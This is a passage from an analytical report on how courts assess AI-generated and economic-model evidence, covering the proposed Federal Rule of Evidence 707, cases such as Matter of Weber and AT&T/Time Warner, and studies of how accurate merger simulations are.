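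A damages model can also include harm that is no longer at issue in the case. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers around Philadelphia alleged that Comcast had raised prices through four practices. The trial judge let them proceed as a class only on the claim that Comcast had deterred "overbuilders", companies that build a second network where one already exists. The subscribers' expert estimated damages of about $876 million by comparing actual prices with those he would have expected without any of the four practices, and he conceded that his model did not separate their effects. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a damages model must measure only harm from the theory of liability still in the case.

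Suppose a monthly bill was $60 and would have been $50 without the four practices, but deterring overbuilders accounted for only $3 of the difference. The model would have overstated the relevant damages more than threefold, even if its arithmetic was right. The ruling concerned whether the subscribers could sue as a class, not whether the model was admissible, but judges have since applied the same reasoning under Rule 702. A party that asks an AI agent what a merger would do to prices will get one number that combines every effect, so it would be wise to ask for a separate run for each effect it intends to prove.

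*EcoFactor v. Google* (2025) concerned the facts underlying a damages estimate. A jury found that Google's Nest thermostats infringed an EcoFactor patent. Patent damages often depend on the royalty the two companies would have agreed on had they negotiated before the infringement began. EcoFactor's expert took his rate from three earlier licences and told the jury that those licensees had agreed to pay it. But each licence set a lump sum and described the rate as what EcoFactor believed was reasonable. Two of them also said that the payment was not a royalty based on sales.

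The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, found that the expert lacked sufficient facts or data. It threw out an award of about $20 million and ordered a new trial on damages. Two of the ten judges dissented in part, objecting that the court had agreed to rehear a question about expert evidence but then decided a question about what contracts mean. The flaw in the expert's testimony could be found without understanding econometrics. An AI system can make the same mistake by misreading a contract and then calculating correctly from the misreading, so a judge should ask for the documents behind each important input.

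### An expert who could not explain the software

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge had to evaluate testimony from an expert who had checked his calculations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The expert had estimated how much a family trust lost because the trustee kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. In court he could not recall what he had asked Copilot, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked.

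The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in a certain Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, but he reasoned that any variation called the tool's reliability into question. He rejected the damages estimate for this and other reasons. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability. New York courts still use the older *Frye* test at such hearings, which requires that experts in the field generally accept the method.

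The experiment suited this question, which has one right answer that anyone can work out from the fund's published returns. It would be a poor general test. Chance affects real epidemics, so a good epidemic simulation also gives a different result on each run, and a competent analyst reports the spread. Three identical answers would not have shown that Copilot was right, since language models tend to repeat their mistakes, as He found. The missing prompt seems a better reason to distrust the check than the $3,000 spread, because without the prompt nobody could find out what Copilot had been checking.

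The problem persists. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. In both cases, though, the opposing lawyers could question a person.

### When no expert testifies

Suppose Henkel had asked an AI agent whether buying Liquid Nails would raise prices, and had offered the printout as evidence through the testimony of the employee who typed the question. She could confirm that the printout was genuine, but not say why the agent chose its data or whether its method works.

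Rule 702 covers the opinions of expert witnesses, and the witness would not be giving one. Rule 701 stops non-expert witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge, but she could reply that she was only reporting what the software produced. The company might not even need her testimony, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate a computer's output, although the certificate only shows where the output came from and does not show that it is accurate.

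Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives a starker example in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He says no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate for AI, because experts must already show that their tools are reliable. He sees a gap only when the witness is not an expert.

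The advisory committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Such evidence would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert's opinion, but the rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

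The committee preferred a new rule to another amendment of Rule 702, which it had changed only in 2023 and which covers every kind of expert. It published the proposal without committing to go ahead, and wanted comments partly to find out whether any rule was necessary.

### The objections to Rule 707

The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put the total at more than 70, presumably because some comments came late.

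The Justice Department argued that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department warned that Rule 707 was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". Its representative told the committee in May that the department would rather have no such rule.

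Federal public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, said they were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought it was time to act. The department and the defenders both have clients to protect, since prosecutors offer much of the software evidence that defendants want to challenge. The defenders are more persuasive about whether the problem exists, because they could point to cases. Their account is less informative about civil litigation, where a party with millions at stake will normally hire an economist.

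Business-oriented groups worried about what would happen once such evidence was admitted. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), Washington Legal Foundation supports the rule's goals but argues that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It and other commenters feared that a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert could become a recognised way to avoid calling one. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, asked whether AI evidence that passes the judge's screening can be properly tested at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

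Many commenters also thought "machine-generated" far too broad, since it might cover faxes, emails and data copied from a phone. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, suggested that an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool used to find patterns or infer relationships in those contents is doing an expert's work. The same distinction would separate a spreadsheet of adhesive sales from an AI agent's estimate of how a merger would affect those sales.

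Others wanted separate standards for machine-generated evidence. One objection, in testimony for a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), was that the link to Rule 702 would require judges to translate the vocabulary of human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee kept the link because AI analysis often comes with an expert. Separate standards could subject the same analysis to different tests depending on whether an expert, such as an economist, presented it.

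### What the revised rule would require

In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft for further study. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires the proponent to give the other side fair notice. It does not cover facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. Most importantly, the proponent would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances.

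The committee also considered two stricter drafts. One always required an expert to establish reliability, and the other also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the more flexible draft, which leaves room for AI systems that may one day have track records good enough that no expert is needed. That draft only partly meets the objection from Lawyers for Civil Justice, because an expert might satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps in writing, and never face the jury. Its explanatory note concedes that the inability to cross-examine AI is a concern, and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

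The note also lists what a judge should look at, and most of it would suit an AI estimate of any kind:

- whether the inputs, including the training data, are adequate for the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system
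- whether the opponent has learned as much about the process as it would about a human expert's

For the adhesives merger, "similar circumstances" would have to mean tests on completed mergers, not a forecasting tournament. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe the system's training and show a low error rate. A number directly from a language model would probably fail on both counts. A regression written by an AI agent might pass because an economist could go through it line by line, but a party with such an economist could call her to testify under Rule 702 instead.

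The committee decided to present this draft and a possible rule on deepfakes to technology experts and practising lawyers at a conference, rather than publish the draft for another round of comments. The committee's autumn meeting is on October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. According to a May calculation in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect in any form for more than three years.

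The federal judiciary may never adopt a rule on AI evidence. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee that supervises all the federal rules next meets on January 5, 2027. For now, a federal judge who receives an AI analysis without an expert has to work out how to apply the general rules. The simplest course is probably to tell the party to produce an expert or do without the analysis, as the Justice Department described.

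### Hearsay and disclosure

Bellin's *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution* draws on a much older rule, the one against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does, so courts have mostly held that a computer's own output is not hearsay.

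The advisory committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the same fact could support the opposite view, since being unable to question software is a good reason to exclude its conclusions unless an expert takes responsibility for them.

In the Henkel example, treating AI output as hearsay would prevent the employee from repeating the agent's conclusion, and the judge would not have to assess its error rate. An economist could still rely on the agent's work under Rule 703, which lets experts use inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would. But the exceptions to the hearsay rule could cause problems. One admits records that a business makes routinely, and a company that ran the same AI analysis every month might claim that its printouts qualified.

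Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has concentrated on disclosure. Its draft rules would let a court require a party that offers acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the support for its validity and reliability (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). Evidence that a court finds to be undisclosed AI output, including deepfakes, would be presumed inadmissible. The first rule covers material that AI produced in whole or in part, so it would apparently apply to evidence from an expert who used AI, as in *Weber*, as well as to AI evidence offered without an expert.

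Prompts were the hardest part, because they may reveal a party's legal strategy and lawyer-client privilege arguably protects them, so the draft gives the opponent no automatic right to see them. The committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, told Wilbur that a party may withhold its prompts, but the court may then refuse the evidence. As an example, he contrasted two prompts, one asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues and the other asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity.

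This concern seems justified, since mentioning sceptical analysts in the prompt more than halved the models' accuracy on direction questions in He's tests. But disclosing only the final prompt may not be enough, because a party could try thirty wordings and keep the one whose answer best helps its case. A judge who orders disclosure should require the discarded attempts as well. The committee has sent its draft to Ontario's attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November.

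### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical as systems became more complex, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then applied an old presumption about mechanical instruments to computers.

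The Post Office used records from Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting software, to prosecute people who ran its branches. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have had. When the branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference and often alleged theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

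The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's faults properly and disclose what it knew about them. The presumption that the computer was working properly made those failures far more damaging, because a branch operator needed evidence of a fault to challenge the records, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. A person facing an AI-generated estimate could be in much the same position if only the supplier has the logs and test results.

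In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software. The ministry suggested leaving routine digital material, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, out of scope. Owens made a similar distinction in the American debate.

Even if nobody rebutted it, the presumption that a computer was working properly would do little to show that a what-if estimate is accurate. Horizon was supposed to add up transactions, so a wrong total meant that something had malfunctioned. A language model can run exactly as its developers intended and still predict an effect twice its actual size, as GPT-4 did when it predicted the results of survey experiments.

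## How judges weigh merger simulations, and how accurate the simulations are

After a court admits an economist's estimate, the judge must decide how much weight to give it. Merger cases best show how judges do this with a what-if model. Economists have simulated mergers since the mid-1990s, judges explain in written opinions how they assessed the results, and researchers have compared the simulated prices with the prices companies later charged. The simulations have often misjudged the size of price rises, sometimes badly, but they seem to identify the most harmful mergers better than simpler methods do.

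### From sales data to a predicted price

A merger simulation is a structural model that predicts what prices companies would charge if two of them had the same owner. Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, set out the standard method. To see how it works, suppose two companies each sell 100 tubes of adhesive at $10. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

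The analyst first estimates demand from past sales. Suppose product 1 loses 25 tubes for every dollar added to its price, and a quarter of those lost sales go to product 2.

The analyst then infers what each tube costs to supply, on the assumption that each company has already chosen its most profitable price. At that price, a tiny increase gains as much on the tubes the company still sells as it loses on the tubes it no longer sells. In Björnerstedt and Verboven's *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, the condition for the price of product j is

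qⱼ + Σ (pₖ − cₖ) × ∂qₖ/∂pⱼ = 0

where q is the quantity sold, p − c is the margin on each unit, and ∂qₖ/∂pⱼ is the change in sales of product k for each dollar added to the price of product j. The sum covers every product the company owns. Before the merger, company 1 owns only one, so 100 − 25 × margin = 0. The margin must be $4, and the cost must be $6.

Next, the analyst changes the ownership. With both products in the sum, the left side of the condition for product 1 becomes 100 − 25 × 4 + 6.25 × 4, or 25. The positive result means the merged company would profit from a higher price, because it now keeps the buyers who move to product 2.

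Finally, the analyst solves for the prices that bring the condition back to zero for every product, including rivals' products. If these are the only two products and demand follows a straight line, both prices rise 6.7 percent, to $10.67.

Agencies also use a quicker approximation, which economists call upward pricing pressure. It needs only the share of lost sales that the other product picks up and the margin on that product. If 25 percent of the sales lost on product 1 go to product 2, which earns a margin of 4, then

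upward pressure on product 1 = 0.25 × 4 = 1.00

on a price of 10. The merged company has the same reason to raise its price as if each tube had become $1.00 more expensive to make. The effect on shoppers depends on how much of that dollar the company passes on. A cost saving of $0.30 a tube offsets part of it.

| | No cost saving | Saving of $0.30 a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Upward pressure | $1.00 | $0.70 |
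| Price rise if the company passes on half | 5% | 3.5% |
| Price rise if the company passes on all of it | 10% | 7% |

The saving would have to reach $1.00, a sixth of the cost of a tube, to remove the pressure completely. If an analyst has no good evidence on savings and uses the average from past mergers, that figure would tend to be too high for the mergers that worry courts most. *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2026) gives a reason. Companies propose mergers that they expect to be profitable. A merger that lets them raise prices a lot can be profitable without any savings, while one that leaves prices unchanged usually needs savings to be profitable.

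### The same data, two answers

A full simulation replaces the guess about how much the company passes on with an assumption about the shape of the demand curve, and that assumption can affect the predicted price more than anything in the data. A straight line implies that buyers become more sensitive to price as the price climbs, which discourages large increases. A second curve might instead assume that each 1 percent rise in price always reduces product 1's sales by 2.5 percent, with a quarter of those lost sales still going to product 2. At $10 the two curves have the same sales, the same response to a small price change and the same inferred cost of $6. But with the second curve the merged company would charge $12.86, a rise of 29 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the straight line.

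Sales data can sometimes show which demand curve fits better, but only over the range of prices that shops have charged. *Upward Pricing Pressure As A Predictor Of Merger Price Effects* (2017) tested the approximation on artificial markets with known price effects and found that its predictions were quite accurate for several standard demand curves but too low for more sharply curved ones. Its errors were not consistently larger than those of a full simulation that used the wrong curve. A judge therefore shouldn't assume that the more elaborate model is more accurate, and should ask what the result would have been with another reasonable curve.

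The standard model also assumes that companies compete in the same way after the merger as before, so it leaves out the risk that companies will collude more easily once there are fewer of them. It usually leaves out new competitors and changes in quality too.

### The bargaining model in AT&T/Time Warner

The best-known case in which a judge rejected a merger model involved two companies that were not direct competitors. In 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner in a $108 billion deal. Time Warner owned Turner, which licensed channels such as CNN and TNT to DirecTV and its rivals. The US government sued to stop the merger, arguing that it would let Turner charge those rivals more.

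Carl Shapiro, the government's economist, used John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which the price two parties agree on depends on how much each would lose without a deal. If Turner and a cable company fail to agree, the cable company's customers lose Turner's channels (a "blackout"), and Turner loses fees and advertising revenue. After the merger, Turner's new owner would profit from customers who switched to DirecTV because of a blackout. A blackout would therefore hurt Turner's side less, so Turner could demand a higher price.

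Suppose a cable company has 10 million subscribers. In a long blackout 9 percent of them leave, a fifth of those who leave switch to AT&T, and each is worth $500 to AT&T. The merger then makes a blackout $90 million less costly for Turner's side:

10,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.2 × $500 = $90 million

If the two sides split the difference equally, Turner's price rises by $45 million. Suppose the cable company passes all of that on to its subscribers, while AT&T gives its own customers $30 million of savings from the merger. Consumers as a whole lose $15 million. But if only 5 percent of subscribers would leave in a blackout, Turner's price rises by $25 million, and consumers gain $5 million. (Only the 9 percent comes from the case.)

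The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reported Shapiro's actual figures in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc* (2019): $587 million a year in extra fees for rival distributors and $352 million in savings for AT&T. He separately estimated how much of each would reach consumers, and concluded that consumers would pay a net $286 million more in 2016 and larger amounts in later years.

### Why the judge rejected the inputs

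Judge Richard Leon ruled for AT&T in June 2018. He accepted that Nash's theory could apply to this type of negotiation but rejected most of Shapiro's inputs to the model. Ordover, Sidak and Willig (2018) quote the main passages of his ruling in *Is Professor Salop Right That Judge Leon Bungled United States v. AT&T?*

| Input | What Shapiro used | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers who would leave in a long blackout | 9 percent | A consultant's report was a source for the figure, and Shapiro did not know that someone had changed the report's number after executives saw it |
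| Leavers who would give up pay television altogether | 10 percent | AT&T's side argued for nearly 20 percent, which would leave fewer people to switch to AT&T |
| AT&T's profit on each customer | 2016 data | The judge found the data outdated and inflated, and 2017 data removed most of the predicted harm |
| Turner's existing contracts | Left out | They would limit price rises until 2021 |
| Turner's offer of arbitration | Left out | It ruled out blackouts during a dispute for seven years |

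AT&T's lead economist, Dennis Carlton, testified that changing 10 percent to 20 percent in the second row would be enough to turn the predicted harm into a benefit. Judge Leon found that the government had too little evidence for 10 percent. Because the government had the burden of proof, he did not need to find that 20 percent was correct, and he did not do so. A legislator would have had no such rule to apply, and might reasonably have concluded from the same model that some harm was likely but that nobody could say how much.

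A week after the government sued, Turner promised about 1,000 distributors that an arbitrator could settle any dispute over fees, and that they could keep its channels in the meantime. Shapiro agreed that his model did not cover this offer and said that it would take "a completely different model" to do so. The judge therefore had to rule on a merger that Shapiro had not modelled. The merger went ahead with the offer in place, so the prices that Turner later charged can't show whether Shapiro's estimate for a merger without it was right.

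### The evidence from past mergers

Carlton used a regression instead of a bargaining model. He studied earlier cases in which one company had owned both a distributor and channels, including Comcast's takeover of NBC Universal in 2011, and found no statistically significant effect on what distributors paid for channels. Executives also testified that shared ownership had never influenced their negotiations. Judge Leon found this evidence more persuasive than Shapiro's model, and the government had no comparable study.

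It was reasonable to want evidence from real mergers, but Carlton had only a few to study, and finding no significant effect doesn't show that there was none. Shapiro objected that they were different types of merger. In the Comcast case, the government had also required arbitration, which may be why prices did not rise. The appeals court thought this made the comparison better, because Turner was offering something similar. If so, the Comcast evidence supports the view that a merger with arbitration is harmless, but it is much weaker evidence about the merger Shapiro had modelled.

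AT&T and DirecTV had themselves told the Federal Communications Commission that a distributor that owns channels has an incentive to charge its rivals more. Judge Leon gave this little weight because the companies had commented as competitors and the industry had since changed. He also discounted testimony from rival distributors, partly because they had an interest in the outcome, but did not discount testimony from Time Warner's executives on that ground. The appeals court accepted the different treatment because the distributors had mostly speculated about the future, while the executives had described what they had done.

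### Salop's criticism and the reply

In *The AT&T/Time Warner Merger* (Salop, 2018), the economist Steven Salop argues that Judge Leon misunderstood the theory. Judge Leon doubted the model partly because a long blackout would be disastrous for Turner and would almost certainly never happen. But the theory is about the threat of a blackout. Similarly, a union can win higher pay by being able to strike, even if it never does, and anything that makes a strike less painful for its members strengthens its position. Salop adds that nobody has to threaten a permanent blackout, because a threat to hold out a little longer is credible and has the same effect.

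Salop also criticises the judge's reliance on testimony that Turner's negotiators would ignore DirecTV's interests. A company normally tries to maximise its total profit, and if courts accepted promises not to, Coca-Cola and Pepsi could merge by promising that each brand would look after its own profits. When considering AT&T's savings, however, Judge Leon had accepted that the merged company would act as one. Salop suspects that these mistakes affected the judge's view of the other evidence. He also notes that the experts' written reports were not part of the record and that Shapiro had only two and a half hours for his main testimony, which seems very short for a model with so many contested inputs.

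Ordover and colleagues reply that a large company may sensibly let its divisions negotiate separately when the gain from coordinating them is small and uncertain. Their better argument is that even if Salop is right about threats and total profit, the government still had to show how many customers would switch to AT&T and what they would be worth. Modest changes to those inputs turned the predicted harm into a benefit, and Shapiro gave no margin of error. Salop acknowledges that his article does not analyse the inputs.

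They overstate one point when they say that multiplying uncertain inputs produces more uncertainty than the sum of the separate uncertainties. Two independent 10 percent errors combine to about 14 percent. The main difficulty is that the final figure was the difference between two large amounts. In the invented example, a 14 percent error in the $45 million price rise is about $6 million, more than 40 percent of the $15 million net harm.

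Neither side was neutral, since Salop had advised a company that was worried about the merger, and Ordover, Sidak and Willig had signed a brief supporting AT&T. Salop seems right about the theory, but his critics seem right that the government's case would have failed even if the judge had made no mistakes.

The appeals court upheld the ruling in February 2019. It called some of Judge Leon's statements problematic and found that he had wrongly treated AT&T's $352 million in savings as savings for consumers. But it decided that this error had not affected the result, and an appeals court can overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Its decision is therefore weak evidence about which economist was closer to the truth.

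### What judges usually do with economists

Courts relied on economic experts to a medium or high degree in 15 of 17 decisions (88 percent) in US government merger challenges between 2007 and 2020, according to Rafkin and Kuykendall (2021) in *Antitrust Cancel Culture*. They excluded an eighteenth decision because it depended on a single factual question that needed no economics. They were checking a claim by some antitrust lawyers that opposing economists cancel each other out, so that judges decide on other grounds. The judge said that the experts cancelled each other out in only one of the 17 decisions, about the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint.

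No court decided a case on economics alone, and company documents and industry witnesses tended to matter more. Judges favoured models that agreed with that evidence, even when they saw flaws in the models. In a case about food distributors, the judge hesitated to rely on the government economist's precise figures but still found his analysis closer to how the business worked. Criticism of a model rarely helped unless it would have changed the conclusion.

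Judges were much harsher about poor source material. In a 2007 case about oil refineries, the government's economist built his merger simulation on a single pricing document from the seller. The document was a first draft, written in less than a day, that the company had never used. As in *AT&T*, the judge could find the weakness without following the mathematics. That may be fortunate, since the judge in another of the cases later said that his eyes glazed over when he read the economists' reports.

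Rafkin and Kuykendall count a court as relying on economic evidence even when it ruled against a party because it rejected that party's expert, so their 88 percent figure doesn't show that judges usually defer to economists. They also judged the degree of reliance from the opinions, which may differ from what persuaded the judge. Both are practising lawyers who represented a company in one of the cases, and one of them represented a witness in another. They left out hospital mergers and mergers between companies at different stages of supply, such as AT&T's.

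They also report that the government won seven of the nine cases in which the court relied heavily on economists, but only four of the other nine. They say this makes sense because the government has the burden of proof. With so few cases, though, a gap that large would appear by chance about a third of the time.

### A prediction made before the merger

Judges can test a model against the documents in a case, but only completed mergers can show how accurate simulations are. The most informative single test comes from Sweden, because the economists made their prediction before the merger took place. In December 2008 GSK notified the Swedish competition authority that it planned to buy AstraZeneca's painkiller business. They were the only two companies in Sweden selling paracetamol without a prescription. Björnerstedt and Verboven simulated the merger for the authority and gave it a range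 of results for the average price of paracetamol:

| Assumptions | No cost savings | Costs fall by 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred demand model, companies compete | +34.0% | +4.7% |
| Preferred demand model, companies partly coordinate | +28.4% | −0.1% |
| Alternative demand model, companies compete | +12.9% | +1.6% |
| Alternative demand model, companies partly coordinate | +16.1% | +9.0% |

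The authority cleared the merger in April 2009. It wrote that the simulation showed no significant price increases, although that was true only if costs fell by a quarter. It probably put more weight on a coming reform of Sweden's state pharmacy monopoly, which it hoped would attract new competitors. The merged company's prices rose almost immediately. Over the next two years they were on average 42 percent higher than in the two years before the merger, or 35 percent higher relative to rivals' prices.

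The preferred model's prediction of 34 percent was therefore very close, while the alternative model's was far too low. Björnerstedt and Verboven had a good reason to choose the preferred model before they knew the outcome. It implied an average profit margin of 49 percent, which roughly matched the companies' cost information, while the alternative implied 16 percent. A judge can ask for the same check, since it requires only cost records that the companies already have.

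The model was less accurate about individual brands. It predicted that the price of GSK's brand would rise by 60 percent and AstraZeneca's by 21 percent, but both rose by about the same proportion. The predicted average was accurate partly because these errors offset each other. The 2016 version of *Does Merger Simulation Work?* adds that some rivals raised their prices by more than 10 percent, which the model also did not predict. If the merger caused those increases, comparing the merging brands' prices with rivals' prices understates the merger's effect. The pharmacy reform came at the same time, so some of the increase may be unrelated to the merger.

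### Where simulations went wrong

Tests on American consumer brands were less encouraging. Weinberg and Hosken (2013), in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, found that simulations overstated one merger's effect and understated another's. The paper's 2008 version, *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, gives the ranges. The table below adds the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, from Chiang and colleagues.

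| Merger | Simulated price rise | Estimated actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pennzoil and Quaker State motor oil | Usually under 5% | About 4 to 8% |
| Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth's syrup | Usually 5 to 20% | None |
| American Airlines and US Airways, standard model | 1.45% (median) | 2.92% |
| American Airlines and US Airways, machine-learning model | 2.05% (median) | 2.92% |

An agency that relied on the simulations and could challenge only one of the first two mergers would have chosen the harmless one. Weinberg and Hosken found that changes in demand after the mergers explained little of the gap, and that costs would have had to change by an implausible 15 percent or more to explain all of it.

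Other tests found large errors too. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg 2011) studied Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands. The simulations predicted a price rise of about 1 percent, but the actual rise was much larger. An earlier study of six airline mergers, which Weinberg and Hosken summarise, found that simulations missed by an average of 9 or 11 percentage points, depending on the demand model. All these "actual" effects are themselves counterfactual estimates, usually made by comparing the affected products with similar ones that the merger did not affect, so some of the error may come from those estimates. None of the studies covers bargaining models like Shapiro's.

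*Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) collects nearly 1,000 price predictions from European Commission decisions over 25 years. Contrary to a common belief, the merging companies' simulations did not consistently predict smaller price rises than the Commission's. When both sides estimated demand statistically, their predictions tended to converge. These findings are some reassurance against the suspicion that each side commissions whatever result it wants, and Andrews and Ormosi hope they will restore confidence in simulations, which the Commission and companies have used less since the late 2010s. But the study does not test accuracy, because it compares the predictions with one another and not with later prices, and two simulations that share a wrong assumption can agree closely.

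### What machine learning adds

The machine-learning model in the table keeps most of the usual structure but drops the fixed assumption about how companies set prices. Chiang and colleagues trained a neural network on airline routes with different numbers of competitors to learn how fares depend on costs, demand and ownership. For the American–US Airways merger, the network reduced the average squared error in predicted fares by more than 80 percent, so the typical error fell by a little more than half. The median prediction was still about 30 percent too low.

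This is only one merger, in an industry with unusually rich data. Airlines had merged before, and the number of competitors varies from route to route, so the network had many examples to learn from. Chiang and colleagues say a model based more on theory may be better when a merger would create a market unlike any in the data. GSK's purchase, which left one company selling all of Sweden's non-prescription paracetamol, might have been such a case.

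AI can also change the demand estimates that go into a simulation. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) uses product reviews to estimate which books readers see as close substitutes. For two hypothetical mergers between books of the same genre, a plain demand model predicted price rises of 3 and 3.7 percent, while the model based on reviews predicted 5.6 and 8.9 percent. An agency that challenged every merger with a predicted rise of at least 5 percent would allow both mergers under the plain model and challenge both under the review-based one. Because the mergers never happened, neither model's predictions can be checked against actual prices.

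### How a biased model can still rank mergers

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), the largest accuracy study so far, covers 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than actually occurred, but they identified the mergers with large price changes better than either market-share presumptions or quick approximations of a merger's effect.

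A simulation can overstate every effect and still rank them correctly, as GPT-4 did with the survey experiments. Suppose three mergers would raise prices by 1, 3 and 9 percent, and a simulation predicts 4, 8 and 20 percent. If each merger creates a company with a 35 percent market share, a rule based on market share would treat them the same. An agency with only enough staff to challenge one merger should use the simulation to choose it. But a judge who blocks every merger with a predicted price rise above 5 percent would wrongly block the one that raises prices by 3 percent.

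The judge could avoid that mistake by checking how many earlier mergers with a predicted price rise of around 8 percent actually raised prices by more than 5 percent. This takes a large set of mergers simulated in the same way, so the study of 101 mergers is more useful here than the syrup and motor oil cases. Those two cases still show that the ranking can be wrong for any particular pair of mergers.

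The ability to rank mergers is valuable because their effects on prices vary so much. NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices* describes a study of 50 mergers in which a quarter of the price changes were increases of at least 5.3 percent and another quarter were decreases of at least 2.3 percent. In a later version of the study, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman's *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, the average effect was between −0.6 and 1.6 percent. A judge would therefore learn very little from the average about the merger in front of her.

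Officials also make mistakes after a thorough investigation. *When Mergers Get the Green Light* (Buri and Heinonen, 2025) followed five mergers that Finland's competition authority had approved after an in-depth review. Prices rose in two, fell in one and did not change significantly in the other two. Five mergers are too few to show how often officials go wrong, and the authority may have knowingly accepted some risk. But a simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on judgement that also lets some harmful mergers through.

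US law still presumes harm from market shares. Werden's early guide, *Simulating the Effects of Differentiated Products Mergers*, described simulation as a replacement for such presumptions, and the 2026 results support him on accuracy. But market shares are easy to check once a court has settled the dispute over which products belong in the market. The Swedish simulation's results ranged from −0.1 to 34 percent, and the authority cited the reassuring end. A court that relied on simulations would need the full range from each side and a reason for each choice of model.

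Subtracting the average overprediction from every simulated price rise could make some estimates worse. The 101 mergers all went ahead, and that alone could make an unbiased model appear to overpredict. Suppose a simulation predicts a price rise of 10 percent for each of four mergers, and the true effects would be 4, 8, 12 and 16 percent. The simulation is right on average. If an agency uses company documents to identify and block the two worst mergers, the other two raise prices by an average of 6 percent, and the simulation appears to be 4 points too high. A judge who subtracted those 4 points from the prediction for a merger the agency was trying to block would make the estimate worse, because the two mergers it picked out would have raised prices by an average of 14 percent.

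## How regulators, central banks and reviewing courts treat official models

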